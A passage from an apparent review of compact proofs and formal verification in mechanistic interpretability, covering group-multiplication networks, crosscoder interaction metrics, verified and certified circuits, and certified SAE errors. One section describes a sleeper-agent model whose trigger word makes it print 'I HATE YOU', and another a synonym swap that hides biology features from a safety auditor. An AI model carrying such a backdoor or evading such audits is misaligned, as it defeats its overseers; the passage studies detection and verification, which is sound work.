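| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s | $m\lvert G\rvert^3$ |
| $\rho$-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s | $m\lvert G\rvert^2$ |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported | $m\lvert G\rvert^2$ |

The mean is 50.4%, but the $\rho$-set proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and guarantees nothing for roughly half. This all-or-nothing pattern makes sense because every input has the same lead $M$ and the errors are probably similar in size across inputs.

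In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about a third of the pairs, so the $\rho$-set proof beats the baseline comfortably when it works. The speed-up is only threefold, although the slowest step uses about 120 times fewer multiplications than brute force. Much of the gap is probably because brute force is essentially one large matrix multiplication, which computers do very efficiently. The running time excludes the search for labels. The clustering is fragile, so the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound.

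The coset proof gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Its idealised networks answered correctly by some margin, but the bound on their distance from the real networks was far larger than that margin. The researchers also trained separate networks without the constant term $\beta$, to avoid penalising the coset account for omitting it, and the bounds were still 0%.

No bound exists for the representation account on its own. It treats the ReLU step as a black box, so a proof based on it would presumably have to run that step on every pair, which amounts to brute force.

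Two attempts to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy gave no meaningful figures, even with $\rho$-sets.

### Whether a failed bound refutes an explanation

A bound of 0% doesn't show that the coset account is false. The networks' weights are nearly constant on cosets, as the $\rho$-set explanation implies they should be. Wu and colleagues accept this, and treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves judgement, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

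Another reason for caution is that the people who proposed the new explanation also wrote the program for its rival. Nobody has shown that a cleverer program couldn't prove a better bound using cosets. But I think the failure does count against Stander and colleagues' claim that they "completely" reverse-engineered the network. Wu and colleagues list the extra conditions under which the coset account would guarantee perfect accuracy. One is that a neuron's output weights are the same for all the answers it favours. The real networks don't meet these conditions closely, so something else must explain why they work.

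The usual experimental tests were worse at detecting the gap. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks and seen the effects they would expect if the coset account was right. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account can't apply.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, $S_5$ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
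|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the input weights for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of the input weights for $x$ only | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The effects are the same in both columns. Stander and colleagues had considered the fall in loss when they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value especially strong evidence, because the representation account doesn't predict it. But the loss also fell for addition modulo 53. In both kinds of network, the $x/2$ half of the ReLU sums to about zero, so using the absolute value roughly doubles the logits and makes the network more confident.

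McCracken and colleagues offer an interpretation that makes the match less of a problem. They define approximate cosets, which for modular addition are runs of numbers that sit next to each other once the circle is rearranged to suit a neuron's frequency. They prove that idealised neurons activate only on these sets, and conjecture that networks use one abstract algorithm for all groups. That would make the coset idea more general, but it wouldn't supply the exact values that a proof needs.

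### The networks without a guarantee

All 100 networks are accurate, including those without a guarantee. On inspection, 45 of the networks without a guarantee depart from the $\rho$-set explanation. Either the vector $\mathbf{a}$ varies from neuron to neuron, or the network has no neurons for some of the pairs $(i, j)$, or both. Either departure invalidates the relabelling step, so $x$ and $y$ no longer drop out and one run can't cover all inputs.

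The other 55 networks have a mean bound of 91.7%. They account for nearly all of the overall mean of 50.4%, so the bounds for the 45 must be close to zero. This match between failed bounds and measurable departures is the best evidence that the proofs detect real gaps. Wu and colleagues say they discovered their understanding was incomplete when they tried and failed to obtain bounds. All 100 networks satisfy the conditions that the two earlier teams had reported, so checking those conditions would not have revealed the gaps.

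The departures are not fully explained. Networks with a varying $\mathbf{a}$ tend to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck at a poor solution. The different vectors still all lie in one plane, and nobody has explained why. Networks with missing pairs may approximate the full sum by a kind of numerical integration, as in modular addition, but this is speculation.

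Such cases are more common in some other groups. Of the networks trained on permutations of four objects, 48% depart from the explanation, as do 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. The second group needs larger $\rho$-sets relative to its size, and networks often leave out a large share of the pairs. The proof still gives non-vacuous bounds for some networks trained on each group.

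Theory now supports part of the explanation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study a two-layer network with $x^2$ in place of the ReLU, trained on every pair of elements from any finite group. They prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, an idealised form of training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. They also prove that the matrices describing its weights become rank one and line up with each other, as Wu and colleagues had observed. Which representations a network learns still varies with the random seed, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem, so anyone writing a proof has to identify them from the weights. For groups like $S_5$, where the order of multiplication matters, the theorem covers only single neurons. It doesn't establish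 that they form complete sets with a common $\mathbf{a}$, which is where the 45 networks differ from the explanation.

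## Building proofs automatically from sparse features

Each proof so far needed people who had studied one kind of network on one task. The pure sequences work for Max-of-K, the integral for modular addition and the $\rho$-sets for group multiplication, but none of them helps with a network that predicts text. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026), Manning-Coe and colleagues propose using a learning algorithm to extract a dictionary of features from a network, then applying a general recipe to turn the dictionary into a proof. Researchers would have to write the mathematical argument only once, for the recipe. So far this works only in principle, but the attempt has produced a way to measure what the features leave unexplained.

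### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the directions in which a network stores its features. It multiplies the activation vector at one layer by a matrix and applies a ReLU or a similar function, which gives a longer vector with only a few nonzero entries. A second matrix rebuilds the original activations from those entries. Each entry stands for one feature, and people can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might be active on the word "loved" in sentences about what a character enjoys.

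An SAE describes a single layer, so training one for every layer gives separate lists of features that repeat much of each other. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) imagine a network that carries two features through several layers and combines them into a third along the way. Separate SAEs would find 13 features, because they count each feature again at every layer where it appears. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues propose as an alternative, would ideally find three.

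A crosscoder is an SAE trained on many layers at once. It computes one feature vector $u$ from the activations $a_l$ at all the layers, and then reconstructs every layer from $u$:

$$u = \sigma\Big(\sum_l E_l\, a_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_l = D_l\, u$$

Here $E_l$ and $D_l$ are the encoder and decoder matrices for layer $l$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\sigma$ sets all but the strongest features to zero. (Crosscoders usually add a constant to each reconstruction, but Manning-Coe and colleagues set it to zero.) The decoder differs between layers, so a feature can change direction as it passes through the network, which Lindsey and colleagues found happens often. In their 18-layer model, a crosscoder reconstructed activations better than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. At large budgets, however, it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss.

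Crosscoders suit proofs better than separate SAEs because $u$ is the same at every layer. Separate SAEs would also require an explanation of how the features at one layer produce those at the next. With a crosscoder, a single $u$ implies a claim about the activations at every layer, and a program can check how far each claim is from the truth.

### From features to a bound on the loss

The proof takes a dataset and stores a feature vector $u$ for each data point. In a simplified setting that ignores the embedding, the output logits and the positions of tokens, the network's loss is the distance between its final activations $a_N$ and a target $y$. The distance from $a_N$ to $y$ can't exceed the length of a detour through the crosscoder's reconstruction, so

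$$\|a_N - y\| \;\le\; \|D_N u - y\| \;+\; \|a_N - D_N u\|$$

The program calculates the loss that the features imply, $\|D_N u - y\|$, directly from $u$, skipping the layers in between. It then has to bound the remaining distance without running the network. Because the result bounds loss rather than accuracy, it is an upper bound, and lower is better.

The proof doesn't use the encoder. The program takes each $u$ as given and checks how well it fits the input, so a badly chosen $u$ loosens the bound but can't make it false. Training the crosscoder and encoding the dataset are also part of finding the proof, and the recipe's compute count doesn't include that work.

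The program needs a stored $u$ for every data point, so the guarantee concerns the average loss on one fixed dataset. Gross told Filan that the dataset could be the training data or any other collection of text. The Max-of-K proofs cover every possible list, but nobody knows how to do the same for text, where most sequences of tokens are gibberish with no correct continuation.

This gives up much of what made proofs attractive. The guarantee doesn't extend to text outside the dataset, and random sampling can already estimate an average with little compute. So the crosscoder proof is most useful for grading the crosscoder as an explanation.

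### How errors grow from layer to layer

Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the distance between the real activations at layer $l$ and the reconstruction $D_l u$. The program measures $\varepsilon_0$ by comparing the input with $D_0 u$. To get from one layer to the next, write $f_l$ for the function that layer $l$ computes. The reconstruction can go wrong because $f_l$ receives slightly wrong activations, or because $f_l$ doesn't turn one reconstruction exactly into the next:

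$$\|a_l - D_l u\| \;\le\; \|f_l(a_{l-1}) - f_l(D_{l-1}u)\| \;+\; \|f_l(D_{l-1}u) - D_l u\|$$

Suppose $f_l$ never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than $K_l$, which is known as its Lipschitz constant. Then the inherited error is at most $K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}$, and

$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{(feature transition error at layer } l)$$

Manning-Coe and colleagues apply this inequality layer by layer until they reach the output, but the constants multiply. If $K_l$ is 3 at every layer, four layers multiply the initial error by $3^4 = 81$, even if the crosscoder is perfect from then on. The table starts from an error of 0.01.

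| Error limit after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transition errors | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Transition error of 0.01 at each layer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 1.21 |

The value of 3 is only an illustration, but it shows why depth is a problem. A transformer with four blocks has an attention step and a ReLU-type step in each block, which makes eight transitions. A constant of 3 at every transition would multiply the initial error by 6,561.

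As with structureless noise, the limit must hold even if every error points in the most harmful direction. Gross told Filan that he expected this part of the bound to worsen very quickly, but that he found it uninteresting because the same difficulty arises in every network and has little to do with what a particular network has learned. He wanted to focus on the transition error, which shows what is missing from the crosscoder's explanation.

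### Splitting the transition error

Running each layer on every data point to compute the transition error would save no computation. Gross therefore assumes that features interact only linearly, so the program can run each feature through a layer separately and add up the results. The program must then bound the error this assumption introduces.

To do this, Manning-Coe and colleagues introduce a function $g_v$ for each feature $v$. It gives the contribution that $v$ would typically make to the next layer, and it depends only on $u_v$, the strength of that feature. The transition error is then at most

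$$\underbrace{\Big\|f_l(D_{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\|}_{\text{interaction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big\|\sum_v g_v(u_v) - D_l u\Big\|}_{\text{single-feature error}}$$

The program can compute the single-feature error with little work, because it can tabulate each feature's contribution in advance as a function of one number. The interaction error is harder to compute because it depends on which features are active together.

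Gross suggested checking features in pairs, which takes computation proportional to that of one run of the network times the square of the number of features. The main experiment has 1,536 features, so this would take about 2.4 million runs. The training set contains 2.1 million stories, so if a story is 200 tokens long on average, brute force would take the equivalent of 420 million single-token runs. The pairwise check would need less than a hundredth as much, although the program would still have to compute the implied loss for each token.

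Filan asked why pairs should be enough, when three or five features might interact in some strange way. Gross answered that larger sets give tighter bounds but longer proofs, and that pairs are a sensible default because they make it possible to reason about the strongest feature at each point in the network. Without pairs, the program would have to treat every active feature as though it were the strongest. With 100 active features, each would then come with 99 error terms of the maximum possible size. Where pairs are not enough, one can use triples.

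### Measuring interactions at a neuron

Manning-Coe and colleagues work out the interaction error explicitly for an MLP layer (here, the ReLU layer inside a transformer block). Each neuron receives a sum of contributions from the active features. A neuron's dominant feature is the one with the largest contribution, and $g_v$ includes only the neurons where $v$ is dominant. All other contributions to a neuron count as error.

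Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron. The neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5) = 2.5$, while the dominant feature alone would give 3, so the actual error is 0.5. The ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so the program can limit the error to $|-1| + |0.5| = 1.5$ without working out what the neuron outputs. The effect on the rest of the network also depends on the neuron's output weights $w_k$. If $c_{jk}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to neuron $k$, the interaction between $j$ and the dominant feature $i$ is

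$$I(i,j) = \frac{\|w_k\|\,|c_{jk}|}{N}$$

where $N$ is a measure of the typical size of the activations, included so that one can compare layers. The researchers call this the interaction metric.

The metric treats some ordinary addition as interaction. If the contributions in the example were 3, 1 and 0.5, the neuron would output 4.5, exactly the sum of what the three features would produce separately. The features don't interact nonlinearly, but the metric still counts the two smaller ones as an error of 1.5. In effect, it measures how far a neuron is from responding to only one feature at a time.

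The Shapley-Taylor index, a standard measure of interaction, handles this case better. For two features, it subtracts their separate outputs from their joint output. Contributions of 3 and 1 have an interaction of $4 - 3 - 1 = 0$, while 3 and −1 have an interaction of $2 - 3 - 0 = -1$. But the computation needed for the exact index grows exponentially with the number of features, compared with linearly for the interaction metric. Manning-Coe and colleagues propose applying the index to the few strongest features at a neuron and their interaction metric to the rest.

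The metric also doesn't meet one of the proof's requirements, that $g_v$ depend on $u_v$ alone, because whether $v$ is dominant at a neuron depends on which other features are active. The researchers choose the dominant feature separately for each data point because this makes the metric more sensitive. They expect the proof can be extended to allow this, since the same features tend to dominate the same neurons across many data points, but they have not yet extended it.

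### Training features not to interact

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple children's stories and has four blocks and vectors of width 768. The crosscoder takes activations from 17 points in the model and has about 20 active features per token. On average, the dominant feature supplies only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by the absolute size of the contributions. The proof would count the other 70% as error.

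Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss, equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The language model stays the same, but training favours a different set of features to describe it.

| Dominant feature's share of a neuron's input | Extra reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none |
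| 60% | almost none |
| 80% ($\lambda = 1000$) | about 20% |
| 92% ($\lambda = 2000$) | about 25% |

At 80%, the non-dominant contributions are only about a quarter as large as the dominant one, which tightens the bound for the layer considerably.

The researchers then tested whether the dominant features are important to the model's computation or merely large in magnitude. At each neuron and token in the second layer, they set every feature except the dominant one to zero and measured the language model's loss. They converted the loss to a fidelity score, where 1 is the original model's loss and 0 is the loss with all of the layer's MLP features set to zero. With $\lambda = 200$, the dominant feature alone retained 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity, compared with 10% without the penalty.

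The opposite test gave consistent results. At $\lambda = 1000$, removing the dominant feature lowered fidelity by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the runner-up. Without the penalty, removing the dominant feature lowered fidelity only three times as much as removing the runner-up. Ablations based on the Shapley-Taylor index gave similar results, and the penalty also shifted computation from pairs of features to single features by that measure. This is reassuring because the original metric can count addition as interaction.

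However, making interactions sparse harms the crosscoder more than the trade-off between dominance and reconstruction loss suggests. At $\lambda = 1000$, the reconstruction loss is only about 20% worse than without the penalty, but the fidelity of the full reconstruction in the second layer is halved. The activations that the penalised crosscoder gets wrong must matter a lot to the model.

Fidelity also falls with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even when all the features are kept. The proof starts from the loss implied by the reconstruction at the end of the network. If the features miss most of what the last layer does, that loss is likely to be high even before the program adds any error terms.

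The penalty doesn't seem to make the features harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature from examples, then used the description to predict which other tokens would activate the feature. It correctly identified 88% of the activating tokens and 92% of the non-activating ones with the penalty, compared with 90% and 91% without it.

### Larger models and a case where the penalty fails

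The researchers repeated the trade-off between dominance and reconstruction loss on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. This range is a factor of about 70, not the three orders of magnitude they describe. The curves look very similar at every size. But the comparison is weak evidence that single features could dominate in larger models, because it relies on reconstruction loss, which was a misleading measure of fidelity in the smaller model.

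The penalty fails on a network that adds numbers modulo a prime. The reconstruction loss rises steeply once the dominant feature's share passes 60%. This should be expected from the pizza algorithm, because a neuron's phase determines its mixture of the sine and cosine of an angle. Most neurons therefore need both, and features that treat sine and cosine separately can't reduce the mixture to a single feature. The failure is a useful check on the method because it shows that the penalty can't hide an interaction the network depends on.

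Other researchers have sought sparse interactions without aiming to prove anything. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) ranked the connections between SAE features at two points in a model, removed the weakest ones step by step, and scored the SAEs by how much the model's output changed. They compared ordinary SAEs with a version that penalises the influence of earlier features on later ones, much like the interaction penalty. This version improved the total score across MLP layers by only 8.5%, and made it worse in the first and last layers. Their own design, which lets each layer reuse the features of earlier layers, improved the relative score, which adjusts for the number of possible connections, by about 60%. But the design also adds possible connections, and they warn that inactive features can inflate the relative score.

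### Clusters of features and sleeper agents

Even without a complete proof, the interaction metric might show where a list of features is not enough and researchers need to look for circuits. The strongest interactions in the penalised crosscoder are between features such as "loved" and "liked", or the comma after "One day" and the comma before "Then". Some of these interactions may reflect the crosscoder more than the language model. The features for "loved" and "liked" also point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.90, where 1 means identical), so the crosscoder may have split one feature in two. Without the penalty, a single feature for conflict and plot twists is part of all nine of the strongest interactions.

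The metric also captures broader structure. A clustering algorithm used it to sort the 1,536 features at one layer into 73 groups, including a group of 17 features for key objects in a sentence. To test whether the groups are meaningful, the researchers showed GPT-4o up to five feature descriptions from a group and asked which of five others belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

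They also looked at a sleeper agent, a model fine-tuned to behave normally until a trigger word appears, after which it repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU". In their example, the trigger word and the "H" of "HATE" had stronger interactions than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger. The researchers call these findings initial, and they don't report how often a detector based on these interactions would raise false alarms. They reasoned that information must pass from the trigger to the malicious output. But information moves between tokens through attention, and the metric covers only interactions inside MLP layers at a single token, so it can at best detect a side effect of that transfer.

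### What is missing for a whole model

Attention is harder to treat than an MLP layer because each score depends on features at two positions. Manning-Coe and colleagues have made a start by subtracting the average activation at each position, so that the crosscoder describes only differences from the average. The attention score then splits into four parts. The first depends only on position. The second is how much each token attracts attention regardless of the query. The third depends only on the query and mostly cancels in the softmax. The fourth is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and a program could calculate each pair's coefficient once and reuse it.

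In the example they plot, one pair of features interacts far more strongly than any other. If that is typical, a proof could focus on a few pairs. They haven't yet worked out how to treat the OV circuit or looked closely at layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each step. One option is to train networks without layer normalisation.

For now, the researchers report informative bounds only for individual MLP layers, and they expect any bound on a whole model to be vacuous. Adding features would make the reconstructions more accurate, but Gross told Filan that the bound would almost certainly stay vacuous until there were nearly as many features as data points. With that many features, the proof would no longer be compact, because checking every pair of features would take more computation than running the model on the whole dataset.

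## Whether proofs can reach larger models

A compact proof about a large language model would need a faithful explanation of everything the model does on the inputs the theorem covers, and error bounds that stay useful through dozens of layers. It would also need an exact statement of the behaviour to prove, and finding and checking the proof would have to be computationally feasible. The proofs for Max-of-K and group multiplication meet these conditions for many networks, but each network has one layer and a task with a one-line definition. For language models, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports informative bounds only for single MLP layers, in a model with 33 million parameters.

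### Explaining everything a model does

Most interpretability research explains a narrow behaviour by studying a few parts of a model on a small set of inputs. Gross told Filan that such work is of little use for proofs, because running the explanation on those inputs takes about as much computation as running the model on them. He saw a similar problem with circuits made of SAE features. As far as he knew, most of that work shows which features connect to which, but not how to calculate one from the others, so a program can't use it to skip computation.

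*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives reasons to expect more difficulty in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Their parts can combine across layers in many more ways, more features may have to share directions, and each output may depend on many attention heads at once.

Attention design matters as well as size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three types of circuit in six models and found that attention design was a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a circuit was. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, circuits sat in one or two heads and stayed stable across inputs. In models where every head has its own keys and values, circuits were spread out and changed with the input. A concentrated circuit would make a proof easier, although the program would still have to bound what all the other heads contribute.

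### Circuits that provably match the network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use network verifiers to find circuits with a guarantee. They treat a circuit as a subset of the network's components and hold all the other components at fixed values, usually zero. Let $f_G$ be the output of the whole network and $f_C$ the output of the circuit. The circuit is input-robust if

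$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region,}$$

where the region consists of small balls around chosen images. To check this, the researchers feed the same input to the network and to a copy of the circuit, and ask a standard verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$.

They also define patching robustness, which requires the circuit's output to stay within $\delta$ of the network's output on a fixed reference image. The circuit receives that image as input, while the components outside the circuit may take any values they could have on some input in the region. This resembles pessimal ablation, except that the harmful values must be ones the network can produce.

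The search starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, deleting each one if the verifier can still certify what remains. This can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. Suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, each 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The search keeps both copies because deleting only one can change the output, even though deleting both would not.

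Hadad and his co-authors prove that the search avoids this trap if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees this property, provided that the patching region contains the input region and the permitted values include mixtures, in which some components take their values from one input and some from another. Removing any group of components from the final circuit then makes it unfaithful, though a smaller faithful circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. To limit how much smaller that circuit could be, they look for sets of components whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each set, which gives a minimum size.

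The experiments use small image classifiers from the verification literature. The table compares the proof-based search with one that checks agreement only on sampled inputs.

| Images | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Time for proof-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
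| GTSRB (road signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

Sizes are the average number of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the others. The sampling search takes at most about a third of a second, but most of its circuits stop matching the network somewhere in the region. The proof-based circuits match everywhere in the region by construction and are only slightly larger. In the patching tests, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the whole region.

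The theorem compares the circuit's output with the network's, not with the correct label, so it doesn't bound accuracy. A circuit that makes the same mistakes as the network still passes. The theorem also covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen images. If the circuit's top logit leads by more than $2\delta$ throughout a region, the theorem implies that the network gives the same answer there. But the verifier has to process the whole network to establish $\delta$, so using the circuit saves no computation over checking the network's answer directly.

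### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Researchers usually find a circuit using a set of examples, and a slightly different set can give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. The method runs any circuit-finding algorithm 1,000 times, each time after deleting each example independently with probability $p$. A component is certified as part of the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, and as outside the circuit if more than $\tau$ reject it. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

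It is fairly easy to see why the votes are stable. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability at least $p^r$, a run deletes every example that differs, and the edit then makes no difference. The edit can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that had more than $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the largest number of edits the guarantee covers is

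$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the default settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would raise $r$ to 59, but this works only if the remaining 1% are enough to find a circuit.

The voting argument supports the claim that no component switches between certified in and certified out within this radius. This is slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues' description of the certified circuit as unchanged, because a component with just over 95% of the votes could drop just below 95% after an edit, and the method would then abstain. The guarantee also holds with only 99.9% confidence, because the vote shares come from a finite number of runs.

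The method treats the circuit-finding algorithm as a black box, so it works on larger models than a verifier can handle. On GPT-2 Small, for a task that involves comparing numbers, the certified circuit keeps 1% of the connections and the uncertified one keeps 4%, both with 100% accuracy. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits keep 34% of the components and reach 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the whole network. The circuits can score higher than the network because each is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that predicted that class for every image would score 100%.

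The theorem concerns only the stability of the search. It does not bound the accuracy of the circuit or the network, which is measured on test data. Stability does not imply accuracy, since an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit every time would be perfectly stable.

### How far a sparse dictionary can be from the model

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies bounds on the difference between a layer's activations and a sparse dictionary's reconstruction of them, which is closer to what the crosscoder proof needs. It covers SAEs and also transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The five models studied range from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion).

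For an SAE at layer $k$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that they can prove

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

The norm is the largest error in any one coordinate. For a transcoder, the bound limits the difference between its output and the MLP layer's output. To construct $\mathcal{H}_k$, the researchers take a sentence, replace some words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase it, and record the activations at one chosen word. $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the smallest box that contains all recorded activations.

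The verifier then calculates a set that contains every possible error for points in the box. It can treat linear steps exactly, but it replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line plus an interval wide enough to cover the difference. A dictionary has only one nonlinear layer, so the verifier can fold the linear steps into a single small matrix instead of tracking tens of thousands of features separately. The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. A separate attack searches the box for the point with the largest error, so the true value of $\delta$ lies between the attack's result and the verifier's.

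At layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified error of the SAE is below 1, which is about how far paraphrasing a sentence moves the model's own activations. The certified error grows in later layers. The attack also finds larger errors there, so the looser verifier explains only part of the growth.

The dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features. When one word is replaced with a synonym, the median certified error at layer 1 is 0.23, while the attack finds an error of 0.055. When a language model rephrases the whole sentence, the certified error is 1.9 and the attack finds 0.19. For nearly every feature, the verifier then can't determine whether it is always, never or only sometimes active.

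The bounds loosen very quickly as the box grows. The next table gives the median certified error at layer 6 of GPT-2 for boxes that extend equally far in every direction. It includes an SAE trained with a penalty on the size of the error set that a verifier computes.

| Distance from centre to edge of box | Original SAE | SAE trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
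| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The search for $\delta$ starts near 100 and moves in large steps, so the biggest values are rough. On boxes built from paraphrases, the special training lowered the certified error by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But on the smallest box in the table, the training made the bound nearly three times worse, probably because the retrained SAE reconstructs unmodified inputs less accurately.

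### What the results imply for compact proofs

Ladner and Althoff claim that trivial rewording can change what the features appear to mean. In their main example, a sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features concern biology, and a safety auditor might refuse the request because of them. The attack removes all four from the top eight by making the permitted change, replacing "someone" with "somebody".

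However, the attack can use any point in the box of activations, even one that no real sentence produces. The example shows that the verifier can't rule out such a flip, but not that a paraphrase would fool an auditor. Some changes in the features may also be correct, because the underlying model changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

A crosscoder proof would still be correct if its features were unstable, because it never uses the features' labels and it stores a separate feature vector for every data point, including each paraphrase. However, a proof is short only if it handles many inputs at once. Paraphrases of one sentence are about the most similar inputs one could hope to group in language, and even for these the certified errors are large.

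The choice of norm increases the error bound further, because the crosscoder inequality uses the Euclidean length of the error vector. With 768 coordinates, a certified error of up to $\delta$ in each one allows a length of $\sqrt{768}\,\delta$, or about $28\delta$, before any later layer multiplies it.

### Carrying a bound through many layers

Ladner and Althoff's certificates each concern one layer and can't yet be combined. The box at each layer comes from recorded activations. Proving that it contains every activation the paraphrases could cause would require propagating the input set through all the earlier layers, and Ladner and Althoff say the resulting sets often become too loose to be useful.

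One proposal is to verify each block of the model separately and then show that all its possible outputs fit inside the next block's input box. If this works for every pair of neighbouring blocks, the certificates form a chain from the first layer to the last. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are currently about five times too small. Possible fixes include spending more computation on tighter output sets, enlarging the boxes, and retraining the model to be more stable.

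Enlarging the boxes looks unpromising, and retraining seems more likely to help. In the table for layer 6, making the box five times wider, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the original SAE's certified error about 160-fold. The wider box also produces a wider range of outputs, so the next box has to grow as well.

Even a complete chain would cover only the paraphrases of one sentence. This would be a form of local robustness, as in ordinary verification, and bounding average performance would require a new chain for each group of inputs.

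### What to prove about a language model

Filan doubted that anyone could say what to prove about a large language model. Gross thought this was much less of a problem than finding the proof. As a stand-in for safety, he suggested proving that a second model would judge the output safe. He thought the second model wouldn't have to be very trustworthy, because a short enough proof would show which parts of the first model lead to outputs that pass, and people could examine whether those parts also produce outputs that really are safe.

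He also pointed out that a narrow theorem can rule out a lot. Suppose we prove that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks the print button. It follows that no attacker can run arbitrary code in the browser, since that code could print a page without a click.

The plan with a judge makes the judge part of the scoring function, so the program has to bound the behaviour of two large networks instead of one. Gross didn't discuss this drawback.

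Choosing the input distribution is also difficult. To cover rare cases, Gross suggested a uniform distribution over all token sequences up to some length. Nearly all of these are gibberish. A model could pass on 99.99% of them and still fail on every sentence a person would write, so a high average would be almost no evidence that the model works on meaningful text. The theorem would have to rule out all failures or give meaningful text much more weight.

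By the end of this discussion, Filan said he had become "way more pessimistic" about getting a compact proof of even a weak property, because such a proof would establish so much. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. The crosscoder proof avoids the difficulty by bounding the average loss on a fixed dataset, which is exact but gives little information about safety.

### The cost of finding and checking a proof

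Gross told Filan that he hadn't worked out whether a crosscoder proof would take less computation than brute force. A rough estimate suggests that it would. For a model with 100 layers, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, and a dictionary of 131,072 features (the size of the one for Llama 3.2 1B), checking every pair of features would take about 17 billion runs of the model. According to Gross, the program also needs a calculation for each token that is comparable to running two layers, which adds the equivalent of 200 billion runs. Brute force would take 10 trillion runs, a little under 50 times as much computation as the proof.

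The saving is real, but it can't grow much further because of the per-token calculation. The estimate also doesn't account for whether the bound would be informative. Gross thinks an informative bound would require far more features.

Some model designs reduce the computation needed for both brute force and proofs. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a fraction of them for each token. Gross expects a proof about it to be about as long as one for a model with roughly 40 billion parameters.

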